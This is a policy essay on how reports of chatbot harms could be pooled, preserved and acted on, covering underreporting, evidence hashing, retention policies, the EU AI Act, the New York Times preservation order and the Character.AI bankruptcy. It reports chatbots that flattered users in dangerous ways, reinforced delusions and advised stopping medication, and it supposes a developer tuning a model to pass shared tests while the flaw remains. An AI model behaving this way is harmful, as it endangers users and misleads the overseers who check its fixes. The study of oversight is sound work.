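Some harms from chatbots would be easy to detect by pooling reports, and others would be difficult. In 2025, doctors described a man with bromide poisoning who said he had consulted ChatGPT about replacing table salt. The condition is now so rare that three such reports would attract attention. Psychosis and suicide are common enough that many cases would occur among a chatbot's users even if it had no effect, as with heart attacks among Vioxx users. A person whose delusion a chatbot has reinforced may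 also be unaware of the harm, as Wells Fargo's customers were.

### How much goes unreported

Most harm is never reported. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found that a median of 94 percent went unreported. For vaccines, the reporting rate varies greatly with the type of harm. VAERS received reports of roughly 70 percent of the polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine, but fewer than 1 percent of rashes after the measles vaccine.

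In 1986 the US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) found that hospitals reported fewer than 1 percent of their problems with medical devices to the FDA, and that the more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Congress has since required hospitals to report device problems that involve death or serious injury. Mandatory reporting also has gaps. Honda failed to tell NHTSA about 1,729 claims of death or injury between 2003 and 2014.

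For consumer products and finance, the available figures give only a rough idea of what share of problems people report. Each year, SaferProducts.gov receives several thousand reports, while US emergency rooms treat more than 10 million injuries involving consumer products, though most of these injuries aren't caused by a defect. FTC economist Keith Anderson found that about 5 percent of fraud victims complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau.

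If the reporting rate were low but steady, an operator could still compare one month or product with another. When the rate changes, the operator can't easily distinguish that from a change in harm. Gailmard and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report a narrow set of severe events while letting everyone else report voluntarily. They also cite aviation, where pilots who report safety problems to a NASA-run system gain some protection against losing their licenses. Chatbot users have less to fear from officials but may be ashamed of their conversations, so confidentiality would probably matter more to them than immunity.

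### News coverage, organized complaints and unknown user numbers

Reports also rise when people hear about a problem or become angry at a company. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, Dai and colleagues counted about 700 posts a day on the Reddit forum, compared with an average of 125. More than a quarter were complaints about the new version, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. An operator who watched only the total would have raised an alarm without knowing whether GPT-5 was dangerous or users just disliked it.

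Looking at the mix of reports instead of the total helps, and so does restarting the test when a developer releases a new version. But publicity can change the mix too. After a widely covered lawsuit over a teenager's death, more parents would report, and the share of reports from minors would rise even if the chatbot had not changed. The operator could ask when each event happened and analyze events from before the news separately. She could also check whether reports from minors rose for other companies' chatbots. If they rose for all of them at once, the news would be the more likely explanation.

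False reports are a worry because anyone can use a chatbot to write a thousand different complaints in an afternoon. VAERS once accepted a report from a doctor, James Laidler, that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. Staff noticed, phoned him and removed the report with his permission, but phone calls would not work for thousands of plausible reports.

Organized complaints are harder to judge because they may be true. The credit bureaus argued that many of the complaints about them came from firms paid to repair people's credit records, and gave this as a reason for not fully answering some of those complaints. A company accused of harm could use the same argument to dismiss a campaign by injured families.

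Checking a random sample of reports is better than guessing at reporters' motives. If an operator investigates 100 of 1,000 reports and confirms 60, she can estimate that between about 50 and 69 percent of all the reports are correct. She can also count people instead of reports, so that someone who files 151 has no more weight than someone who files one. Dai and colleagues mention paying for reports that prove correct, which would reward care but might also attract people who go looking for problems to report. Nobody appears to have run an AI reporting channel at scale, so it is unknown whether these measures would withstand a determined attack.

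A more basic problem is that user numbers are missing. The test for minors requires their true share of users, which only the developer can estimate, and its estimate can be wrong because children lie about their age. The share of users may also be the wrong comparison. If minors spend twice as long with the chatbot as adults do, they have more chances to come to harm.

Drug safety researchers partly avoid this problem by comparing reports with other reports. Suppose that 30 of 500 reports about one chatbot (6 percent) describe advice to stop medication, compared with 40 of 4,000 reports about its competitors (1 percent). The sixfold difference deserves investigation, and researchers can find it without knowing how many users either group has. But if users of that chatbot then file 2,500 complaints about a discontinued model, the medication reports fall to 1 percent of its total and the difference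 disappears.

Vaccine researchers have a stronger method for testing suspicions raised by reports to VAERS. The Vaccine Safety Datalink uses medical records from health care organizations, so it covers people who had no side effects as well as those who did. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be to search the developer's own records of conversations for the specific behavior that users had reported.

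### Data that could settle whether the reports are useful

The studies so far show that pooled reports can reveal a pattern in hindsight. To learn whether they would do so in practice, an operator would have to choose the harms and alarm thresholds in advance, publish them, and then follow a chatbot through several releases. The operator would also need to record every alarm, including those that led to no finding, and every serious defect discovered another way.

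For each version, the developer would have to supply the number of users by month and age group, and estimate how often the behavior occurred by examining a random sample of conversations, whether or not anyone had complained. It could publish only the rates, as OpenAI did for signs of psychosis and mania, provided an outsider could check how it had counted. The reports would be useful if the number per user rose when the measured behavior became more common. They would be a poor guide if they followed news coverage instead, or stayed flat while the behavior doubled.

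A survey could ask a random sample of users whether a chatbot had harmed them and whether they had reported it. The answers would show how readily minors, adults and relatives report harm, which can't be learned from conversations. Without that information, the test for minors can't establish who is harmed, because it only measures who complains.

OpenAI may already hold enough data for a first attempt. If it still has the reports that users sent through ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, it could calculate how many reports per million conversations each day were about ChatGPT agreeing with users in dangerous ways. A jump after the April 25 update and a fall after its reversal on April 29 would suggest that the reports reflected the flaw. Press coverage peaked in the same few days and could itself have prompted reports, so the best evidence would come from the hours before the story spread.

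## Keeping the evidence behind a report

OpenAI could compare its users' reports with the April 2025 update only if it had kept both the reports and the conversations they described. Most of the cases so far also depend on someone having kept these records. In Utah, the son could have deleted his chat the evening he wrote it, and OpenAI would then normally have erased its copy within a month. The company has also since retired the model.

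Supporters of independent storage argue that when a company holds the only copy of its users' conversations, its routine deletions can determine what anyone else is able to prove. Opponents answer that these conversations contain some of the most private things people write, and that every extra copy can leak. Both sides can cite the bankruptcy of Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters.

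### What each kind of evidence proves

Screenshots are the evidence people most often have, and they are easy to fake. A browser's built-in tools let anyone retype the text on a web page before capturing it. A genuine screenshot can also mislead because it usually omits earlier messages. For example, a chatbot shown telling someone to stop taking a medicine may be playing a role the user asked for earlier in the conversation.

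A shared link is harder to fake because the developer's website displays the conversation. But the reader may not see the user's custom instructions, which affect every answer, or information the chatbot carried over from earlier chats. The user can also delete the link.

An account export contains the full text of a conversation. ChatGPT's export has included a time and a model label for each message, but the label "gpt-4o" does not distinguish the March 2025 version from the April one, so an investigator has to work out the version from the time. The user can also edit the export, because it is an ordinary file.

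| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | A lead worth checking | Easy to forge or crop |
| Shared link | The chatbot produced these words | May hide settings; the user or developer can remove it |
| Account export | The full text, with times | The user can edit the file |
| Company log | What the system sent, and under which version and settings | The company controls it and may have deleted it |
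| Rerun on the same version | How often the model behaves this way | Cannot show what happened in one conversation |

A user's export and the company's log are much stronger evidence when they agree than either is alone, because the user and the company have opposite reasons to alter the text. The log can also contain information users never see. Character.AI gave risk scores to users it had flagged, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). A high score could help show that the company had signs of danger before anyone complained, which no transcript would reveal.

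Rerunning a reported conversation requires the old model, the hidden instructions the developer placed before each conversation, and the user's settings. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That makes later tests possible, but only if Anthropic gives outsiders access to the preserved models.

None of these sources can prove the injury. The Utah son's doctor, pharmacy or family would have to confirm whether he stopped taking his medication.

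### How long companies keep chats

The table gives the periods that three large companies had published by late 2025. Companies revise these policies, so anyone who needs a record should check the current policy and save a copy of the record at once.

| Company | Usual period | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Longer for legal or security reasons |
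| Anthropic (Claude) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged for breaking its rules; up to 5 years for feedback, or for training if the user allows it |
| Google (Gemini) | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen; up to 72 hours if the user has turned history off |

Some of the exceptions don't suit people harmed by a chatbot. Anthropic's two-year period applies to chats that seem to break its rules. Asking about medication doesn't break them, so a man's conversation about his medication could be deleted sooner than a request for malware. If a user sends a chat as feedback, the company keeps its copy longer, but that copy is still in the company's hands.

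People who have been hurt may also delete the evidence themselves. The grieving parent who complained to the FTC about ChatGPT's "confession" had deleted every conversation. Under OpenAI's usual policy, that parent had about 30 days to ask the company to keep the conversations, and probably did not know it.

### A minimal preserved report

To be useful to a stranger a year later, a preserved report needs at least seven parts. (Images of child sexual abuse are an exception, since copying them can be a crime.)

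| Part | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Transcript | The whole conversation, including the user's own messages, preferably as an export |
| Times | When the conversation took place, with the time zone, and when someone made the copy |
| Product and version | The app or website, the model's name and any version label |
| Settings | Custom instructions, saved memories, uploaded files and any age or parental controls |
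| Harm | What happened, when, and who saw it |
| Consent | Who agreed to storage, who may read the report, and until when |
| Fingerprint | A short code computed from the files, which exposes later changes |

The account of the harm should be in a separate file from the transcript, because a relative may misremember events even when the transcript is exact. The consent entry should record permission for each use, since someone may want a regulator to read a conversation without letting the developer train on it or a researcher publish it.

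The Utah woman could probably have collected most of this in half an hour on her own computer. Her son's consent would have been the obstacle. If he was an adult in a delusional state, he may have been unable to give it, and waiting for him to recover could have meant losing the record. She could have asked OpenAI to preserve the conversation without sending her a copy, leaving the decision about who could read it for later, but OpenAI would have had no general duty to agree.

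### How the fingerprint works

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. The same file always gives the same code, but changing one comma in a thousand-page transcript gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 64-character code that begins 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". As far as is publicly known, nobody can construct a second file that matches a given code.

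Suppose a user computes the code for a transcript in March and sends only the code to an independent recipient, who records the date without needing to see the conversation. In November the user gives the transcript to a regulator. An official computes the code again and compares it with the one from March. If they match, the transcript has not changed since March.

The match doesn't prove that the transcript was genuine in March, because a user could have invented the conversation and then computed its code. A mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty either, since saving a screenshot in another format changes the code. If the user loses the file, the code is useless, because nobody can rebuild a conversation from 64 characters.

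If one company stores both a transcript and the fingerprint computed from it, an employee could alter the transcript and compute a new fingerprint to match. The fingerprint of a short or predictable file can also reveal the file's contents, because an outsider can compute fingerprints for likely guesses until one matches. Adding a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint prevents this.

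Developers could close the largest gap by digitally signing exports. A valid signature would show that the text came from the developer's system and that the user had not edited it.

### Ordering a company to keep its records

In Europe, the AI Office has the most direct power to preserve evidence. Article 75a(6) of the AI Act, in the text from Osborne Clarke, lets the Office order a company to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. An order could cover one conversation or the records of a whole model version. A company that disobeys risks a fine, although the duties that the Office can enforce with daily penalties don't explicitly include retention orders.

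A company could argue that the Office must open an investigation before it can issue such an order. The Act lets the Office use its ordinary powers after a complaint, before it opens an investigation, but the retention power is in a later paragraph and comes "in addition to" those powers. The Office has five years to punish an infringement, but a deleted chat may last only 30 days. It would be safer for officials to send a retention request on the day a credible complaint arrives and argue about its legal force afterward.

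The power also covers only products that the Office supervises, so it would not cover most companion apps built on another company's model. A separate rule requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but few chatbots count as high-risk.

Under Article 73(6), a provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation of a serious incident that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The provider does not have to wait for permission. If the article had applied to ChatGPT in April 2025, OpenAI could still have reversed the faulty update within days, if it had informed the authorities first. The article does not expressly require the provider to keep a working copy of the old version, and it too covers only high-risk systems.

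In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, even before anyone files a case. A family's lawyer can send the company a letter that identifies the account and the dates, which makes it hard for the company to claim later that it didn't expect a lawsuit. If the company still loses electronic records, a federal court can order measures to repair the harm to the family's case. But the court can presume that the records were unfavorable to the company only if the company meant to deprive the family of them. The family has the same duty to preserve evidence, so a user who plans to sue should stop deleting chats.

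### The order in the New York Times case

The broadest known order to preserve chatbot logs came from a copyright dispute. The New York Times and other news organizations were suing OpenAI and wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers or programmers whose contracts required OpenAI not to retain their data.

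OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises, but a district judge upheld the order in June. Judge Wang also turned away users who wanted to intervene. In October she approved an agreement that ended the general duty to keep data as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue saving data from certain accounts that the news organizations had identified. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the news organizations 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

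For more than four months, a court order stopped one of the world's largest chatbot services from deleting most of its users' conversations. The order may have preserved evidence of injuries by accident, but it gave injured users no right to see that evidence. The Utah conversation might still have been lost. If the son had deleted it by the end of March, OpenAI would normally have erased it by the end of April, two weeks before the order.

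The case shows that large-scale preservation is technically possible, but it is a poor model for harm reports because the order covered the private conversations of a vast number of people who had no part in the dispute. An order limited to one account and one week would have been far easier to justify.

### Getting a copy

A user in the EU can request records without a lawsuit under the General Data Protection Regulation. The company must normally provide a copy of the user's personal data within one month, which it can extend by two more for complex requests. The copy should include the user's messages and could include inferences about the user, such as a risk score. The company does not have to include facts about the model that are not personal data, and it may withhold material to protect other people.

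Under the same law, a person who needs data for a legal claim can ask a company to restrict its use instead of deleting it. This less familiar right suits harm reports well. If the data still exists, the company then has to store it but can do little else with it without the person's consent.

These rights belong to living people. A parent can usually exercise them for a young child, but not automatically for an adult one. After a death, the family depends on national law or a court. The estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI in December 2025. Her son had killed her and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI had declined to give the estate the full chats.

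The EU's new Product Liability Directive will help some claimants obtain more than their own data. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants can seek compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, but distress without a recognized condition would not qualify.

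A claimant first has to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the company can try to rebut this. The claimant still has to show that the defect caused damage, though other presumptions can help when the technology is very complex.

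A preserved report could therefore make the claim plausible enough to obtain the company's records, and then help test whether those records are complete. But the company only has to disclose evidence at its disposal. The directive does not require chatbot companies to keep every log in case someone sues, so routine deletion may leave a claimant with nothing to obtain. Courts can also order claimants to disclose evidence, and someone who sues over psychological harm may have to hand over medical records and other conversations.

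Lawyers will probably disagree about whether a new model inside an existing chatbot, such as ChatGPT (on the market since 2022), is a new product. Under the directive's preamble, a substantially modified product counts as new, so users could argue that an update creates a new product if it greatly changes the chatbot's behavior, but probably not for every small revision.

### Character.AI's chats in bankruptcy

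All these tools depend on the company surviving. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. It had about 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on the service, according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). The company hoped to find a buyer to continue the service and said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would otherwise wind the platform down.

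The chatbot's users had reason to think their conversations were private. When asked, it called itself "a safe, confidential space", according to a filing by the Justice Department's bankruptcy office that Smalley quotes. But the company's privacy policy allowed it to transfer personal information if someone bought the business. The company had updated that policy on July 1, while it was trying to sell its assets, and the Justice Department wanted to know what the company had told users in earlier versions.

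The Character.AI asset sale covered chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to registered minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters posing as therapists and doctors. A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected in November that the buyer could resell the data and would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honor deletion requests, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

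At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman to advise it on any sale of user data, according to Nguyen (2026) in *Keeping Kids Safe*. The opening bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it, and its investment backer became known only later.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the Character.AI Team (2026) denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, saying that the new owner will run the service and users will keep their chat histories. The team also says the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any associated data. It does not say whether the buyer must honor deletion requests. The court will consider the sale on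 December 7 and 8.

Leaving the children's accounts out of the sale is good for their privacy, but it makes the evidence less secure. Those records will presumably stay with a company that no longer has a business to run, and the company did not say in its announcement how long it would keep them. At least seven families have sued over suicides or other mental health harms. Parents who discover a similar injury next year may need a conversation that nobody has looked after since the sale. The chats of children who registered as adults could go to the buyer along with the adults' chats.

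Character.AI is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the logs are sold with those assets, a family might have to pursue its claim against what remains of the old company while asking the new owner, which did not cause the harm, for the logs it needs as evidence.

Old conversations may also survive inside the models. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, points out that deleting a child's chats does not prove that a model trained on them is free of their influence. It is still unknown whether Character.AI trained its models on the chats of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide. His mother settled her lawsuit in October.

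Jones and the attorneys general cite earlier FTC cases in which companies had to destroy models built on improperly obtained data. Destroying the model may be the right remedy for the privacy violation, but then no one could rerun a harmful conversation on it. An independent expert could test the model first or seal one copy until the injury claims are over. Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. Those records are worth preserving whichever side wins.

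### The case for keeping less

The bankruptcy is a strong argument against letting companies accumulate years of intimate conversations. Removing names offers limited protection. Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that several months of detailed chats can still identify a person.

An independent archive would have its own dangers. Almost every file in it would contain something painful, whereas a thief who broke into a developer's general logs would have to search for such material among recipes and homework. Courts, police and hostile relatives could also try to obtain the files. Some people would stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought a record might last for years, and a few of them may have nobody else to talk to.

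Conversations also contain other people's secrets, shared without their consent. The Utah son's chat discussed his parents, and someone else's might describe a friend's abortion or a colleague's drinking. The European Commission asks companies that complain about their model suppliers to leave out personal data about other people unless it is strictly necessary, according to PPC Land. That advice is hard to follow with a complete transcript, because removing the private passages can also remove the context.

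The Commission keeps personal data from those company complaints for ten years after it closes the file, then transfers the file to its historical archives. The ten-year period comes from the privacy statement for the companies' channel. Individuals use a different tool with its own privacy statement, so the period for a complaint like the Utah woman's could differ.

Article 75d also lets the accused company read part of the file to defend itself, under negotiated terms that can protect business secrets. Confidential information and officials' internal documents are exempt, but the Office may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. A complainant therefore cannot be sure in advance whether the company will see a psychiatric history in the file.

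For a ChatGPT complaint, OpenAI would normally already have the transcript. From the complaint, it would learn who complained, what the family says happened afterward, and perhaps what a doctor thought. The Office therefore has good reason to keep the medical details in a separate file and release them only if the case depends on them. It has less reason to withhold the transcript, since a company cannot fairly answer an accusation about a conversation it is not allowed to see.

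Most of these objections are strong reasons not to keep everyone's conversations, but they are much weaker when one conversation is kept for a limited time, its author has chosen to report it, and a named person is responsible for it.

### Designs that reduce the conflict

The simplest design is a hold that begins when a user files a report. The developer would preserve the conversation, the settings, the exact model version and any risk scores, and delete everything else on its normal schedule. The hold might last a year, or longer if a regulator or court asked, and the user could end it earlier unless a legal duty prevented it. This hold would have saved the parent's "confession" chat only if the parent had reported it before the deletion took effect.

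An outside body could receive the fingerprint on the same day, along with the date and the type of harm. Without storing the conversation, it could later check whether the developer's copy had changed. FLARE-AI, which keeps no central copy of reports by default, could add a register of these entries without archiving transcripts. But if the developer deleted its copy and the user had none, the register would show only that a record had once existed.

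Fingerprinting each message separately would let a user withhold messages that contain other people's secrets. The user's software would add a random number to every message, compute a code for each, and then combine the codes into one final code. To disclose messages 40 to 60 of a 200-message chat, the user would hand over those messages with their random numbers, plus the codes for the other 179. An official could recompute the final code and confirm that the 21 messages had not changed and came from those positions. The official would also know how many messages the user had withheld, and could ask for more if the missing ones might change the meaning.

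When an outside body does need the full transcript, encryption can prevent it from reading the file on its own. The software locks the file with a random key and splits the key into two parts, neither of which reveals anything alone. The user keeps one part and the outside body keeps the other. A thief who stole the body's files and its half of every key could not read the files. The drawback is that the evidence becomes unreadable if the user's half is lost, so a frightened parent might do better to leave that half with a lawyer or a doctor.

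The evidence also has to survive the company's failure. Developers could name an independent custodian in advance to take over reported conversations and a sealed copy of the model versions involved if the company closed or sold its platform. The custodian could release them to the affected user, a court or a regulator, and would delete them when the time for claims ran out. A bankruptcy judge might still have to approve the transfer, and someone would have to pay for storage. Character.AI's creditors would have had little reason to pay, so a developer would need to set the money aside while it was still solvent.

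## From stored reports to oversight of consumer AI

A custodian can store a report for years without anyone acting on it. The FTC has had the Utah complaint since March 2025, and no law required the agency to do anything with it. Whether a report gets the problem fixed depends on who can use it, what powers they have, and whether anyone can make them use those powers.

### Six uses for a stored report

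| Use | Who could do it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | The FTC, a state attorney general or the EU's AI Office | A credible allegation that falls under their law |
| Justify a demand for logs | The FTC, a state attorney general or the AI Office | Legal power to compel records |
| Test the next model version | The developer or an outside tester | The user's consent and access to the new version |
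| Check a company's incident filings | The AI Office or California's Office of Emergency Services | Both the filings and the public's reports |
| Support a lawsuit | The user, the family or an attorney general | The right to sue and a copy that a court will trust |
| Inform public statistics | An agency or a public database | Permission to publish totals, and the number of users |

Agencies have long opened inquiries and demanded records based on complaints. Turning complaints about a chatbot into tests of its next version is less familiar. Suppose an outside tester has users' consent to use 40 reports of a chatbot discouraging people from taking prescribed medicine. She removes identifying details and writes ten variations of each conversation to make 400 tests. She gives the developer the 200 tests based on 20 of the reports and keeps the other 200 secret. If the next version fails 2 percent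 of the shared tests and 15 percent of the secret ones, the developer has probably corrected the chatbot's responses to the shared tests without fixing the underlying flaw.

Checking a company's filings takes less technical skill. The AI Office receives serious-incident reports from companies and complaints from the public. If 30 people in France complained that a chatbot contributed to a hospital stay, and its developer reported only two such cases, an official would have good reason to ask how the company judged the rest. The gap would not prove a violation, since some complaints could be mistaken.

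### The Utah complaint from intake to reply

If the Utah woman complained today to an agency that wanted to handle her report well, intake staff would record her account, ask for the date and the conversation, and ask whether anyone was in danger. If so, they would give her a crisis line and alert OpenAI the same day, before judging the complaint. Neither the FTC nor the AI Office promises to do this.

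The mother might also write to Utah's attorney general, and her sister might report the same events to a public database. Staff would compare the dates, places and wording, and link the records as one event. They should keep every record, because the sister may have attached a screenshot the mother didn't have.

Next, staff would search for reports of the same behavior by the same product in the same weeks. A handful of close matches would justify having a tester send similar messages many times to the version the son had used. OpenAI has retired that version, so the agency would need the company's help. The tester could use the son's own messages only if the son agreed.

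If the rerun produced the same kind of advice, the agency would ask OpenAI for one month of logs from one account. An official would then decide whether to close the case, ask the company for a correction or open a formal investigation, and would record the reasons. The agency would tell the mother the outcome, but it might have to leave out details of the conversation if her son was an adult.

| Step | United States | European Union |
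|---|---|---|
| Intake | Exists; a Senate bill proposes a separate route for children | Exists |
| Removal of duplicates | Missing: no published procedure for chatbot complaints | Missing: no published procedure |
| Match to similar reports | Exists in part: investigators can search Consumer Sentinel | Missing: no published procedure |
| Rerun | Missing: no agency is known to do this routinely | Power exists; no known use after a complaint |
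| Log request | Power exists; use is optional | Power exists; use is optional |
| Decision | Missing: no duty to decide | Exists only if the AI Office opens proceedings |
| Reply | Missing at the FTC; states vary | Exists in part: a reference number, and a notice if the complaint is out of scope |

Much of the missing work is clerical, such as linking duplicates, searching for matches and sending replies. An agency needs staff and a written procedure for this work, but probably not a new law. Requiring agencies to reach decisions on reports would take legislation, and giving American agencies a reliable way to test retired models might too.

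### What four proposals would add

Data & Society, a research institute that spent more than a year studying how people use chatbots for emotional support, has made the proposal that comes closest to guaranteeing a reply. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) proposes that states require a clear way to report harmful responses, deadlines for answering, and human review of high-risk complaints. Companies would also report high-risk events to the state attorney general or another agency, along with figures such as how often their systems missed a crisis and how long they took to connect a user with human help. Under these rules, a person would have read the Utah complaint. But the proposal does not specify the deadlines or say who would run the complaints process. If the company ran it, OpenAI would still be judging its own product.

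JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, suggests adding a source of evidence that doesn't depend on companies or complainants. The state's behavioral health department would collect data from local mental health agencies on crises associated with digital harms. Clinicians might record cases that patients and their families would never report. The report's other options rely on companies. Users would complain to the operator, which would send the department a yearly report on those complaints and report adverse incidents to state health bodies. A yearly report would come too late for urgent cases, and a summary may omit details that officials need to recognize a pattern.

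JCOTS would have the attorney general investigate violations and impose penalties, but acknowledges that Virginia has no oversight agency with the technical expertise to carry out such a law. A health department can judge whether a patient was in crisis but would need help determining whether a model update had contributed.

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law for states, relies mainly on lawsuits. It would make a company liable for injuries its chatbot causes to users even if the company had taken all reasonable care. Users could download their own chat logs at any time and sue for at least $5,000 for each violation of the bill's privacy rules. The son could have obtained his conversation and sued if he was injured, but the bill creates no public complaint channel, so his mother would have had nowhere new to report it.

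One clause of the model bill would also make official investigations harder. It would let a government body compel a company to produce chat logs only with a wiretap warrant, which courts grant for criminal investigations. An attorney general bringing a civil case under the same law might therefore be unable to demand the relevant conversations. The clause addresses a serious concern by protecting users from officials who want to search their private thoughts. An exception for conversations that users have reported and agreed to release would preserve most of this protection.

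The Stanford proposal focuses the most on the agencies that would receive reports. Gailmard and colleagues recommend a central intake point that passes each report securely to the agency with the relevant expertise, such as the FTC for deceptive products or the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices. They would offer legal protection to companies that report promptly and have not been willfully negligent. Their plan would help an agency recognize that the Utah complaint was part of a pattern, but the design elements they list do not include a reply to the person who reported.

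None of the four clearly gives a complainant the right to a reasoned decision from a public body.

### Federal bills with a public route

The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) has the clearest route for public reports among that year's federal bills. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it in June. The FTC would have 180 days after enactment to create a way for users, parents, teachers, researchers and advocacy groups to report incidents involving a child's use of a chatbot. It would also publish standards for what counts as reportable, which would have to cover content that promotes serious harm, sexually explicit content directed at children, and significant failures of age checks or parental settings.

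The bill would help the Utah woman only if her son was under 18. It would not require the FTC to answer a report, investigate it or send it to the company. Companies would have to run their own reporting channels and give law enforcement any report it requested. A parent who wrote to a developer about a child's violent conversation could therefore create a record that police could obtain, and the company should tell parents this before they file.

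Another clause could limit the use of evidence. It would let companies use data from their crisis-response systems only to help the user concerned, and share it with outsiders only as needed for crisis notifications. This would stop a company from selling data about a child's crisis to advertisers, but it could also stop outside researchers from checking how often the system had failed to notice a child in danger.

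Other federal bills have different aims:

- The U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) has no public reporting route in its main provisions. It repeats the wiretap-warrant rule but preserves state attorneys general's existing powers to compel evidence, so a state might be able to obtain logs that the FTC could not.
- Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, certain developers would have seven days to report dangerous model behavior and security failures to the Commerce Department, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. The reports would be exempt from public disclosure.
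- The KIDS Act, which passed the House in June, has a section called "Reporting mechanism". The contents list in the Congressional Record (2026) places it among the rules for online platforms, and JCOTS mentions no reporting route in its summary of the chatbot rules.

### One central body or many linked ones

A central body would spare people from classifying the harm they report. The Utah complaint concerned medicine, mental health, a consumer product and possibly a child, and each could fall to a different office. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* gives a related reason: the same model can cause many kinds of harm in many settings. An official who sees only the medical complaints might miss that the model also agrees too readily with people planning bad investments.

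The argument for using many bodies is that they already exist and understand their subjects. A central office would need years to learn what drug regulators know about dosing errors, and if its leaders lost interest in chatbots, every complaint would be delayed. It would also hold many painful records in one place. Gailmard and colleagues try to get the advantages of both by combining central intake with existing agencies. This is probably the best arrangement, provided that each report keeps one case number as it moves between agencies and one office remains responsible for answering the reporter. Otherwise, each agency could assume that another was handling the report.

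### A regulator or an independent organization

A regulator can compel evidence and order a correction, but its priorities may change after an election. An independent organization can publish findings a government would rather withhold, and people who fear officials may be more willing to confide in it. But it usually has to ask the developer for logs, and the proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would have the same weakness.

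Governments can split the work between a technical center and a regulator. Gailmard and colleagues cite CERT/CC, which Carnegie Mellon University runs with federal money, as a partnership that gave the government technical skill it lacked. A similar center for chatbots could receive reports, link duplicates and run tests, then refer the serious cases to a regulator, though the regulator might ignore them.

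EU law already addresses that problem by requiring the AI Office to give national authorities a reasoned answer within four months. Lawmakers could give an independent center the same right to an answer. The regulator could still choose its cases, but it would have to give its reasons to a body able to judge them.

### A duty to answer

Agencies resist a duty to answer reports because they fear the workload, but the workload depends on what counts as an answer. Suppose an agency receives 50,000 reports a year and each employee works 1,700 hours. If a short personal reply takes ten minutes, the agency needs about five people to answer everyone. If it spends 40 hours investigating each report, it needs nearly 1,200.

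A sensible duty would therefore require a receipt for everyone who files a report, a short statement of the outcome by a fixed date, and a full investigation only of selected cases. The statement could be as short as "we found 14 similar reports and are testing the product". Even brief replies would leave staff less time to look for patterns, but people who hear nothing may stop reporting, and some will file the same complaint in several other places.

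### Public or confidential records

The public knows about the Utah complaint only because journalists could request it from the FTC, which is a good reason not to exempt all reports from disclosure. But confidentiality protects the privacy of people who file reports, and companies may report less if rivals and plaintiffs can read everything.

The U.S. Senate bill would keep the full reports of its yearly child-safety audits confidential, but the FTC would publish a short summary of each and a yearly account of trends. The bill has no similar rule for the incident reports that parents send. For those, the product, month, type of harm and outcome could be public, while only investigators and approved researchers could read the transcript. Gailmard and colleagues found that all 11 reporting systems they compared give the public at least some data, so complete secrecy would be unusual.

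### Who pays

Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a brief by Gailmard, Drew Spence and Daniel Ho, argues that a reporting system can be built without massive new spending or a new agency, because a government can start small and work with partners. That is plausible for a basic form and database, but reruns and log analysis need engineers. The federal body best placed to supply them, then called the US AI Safety Institute, had a budget of $10 million in 2024.

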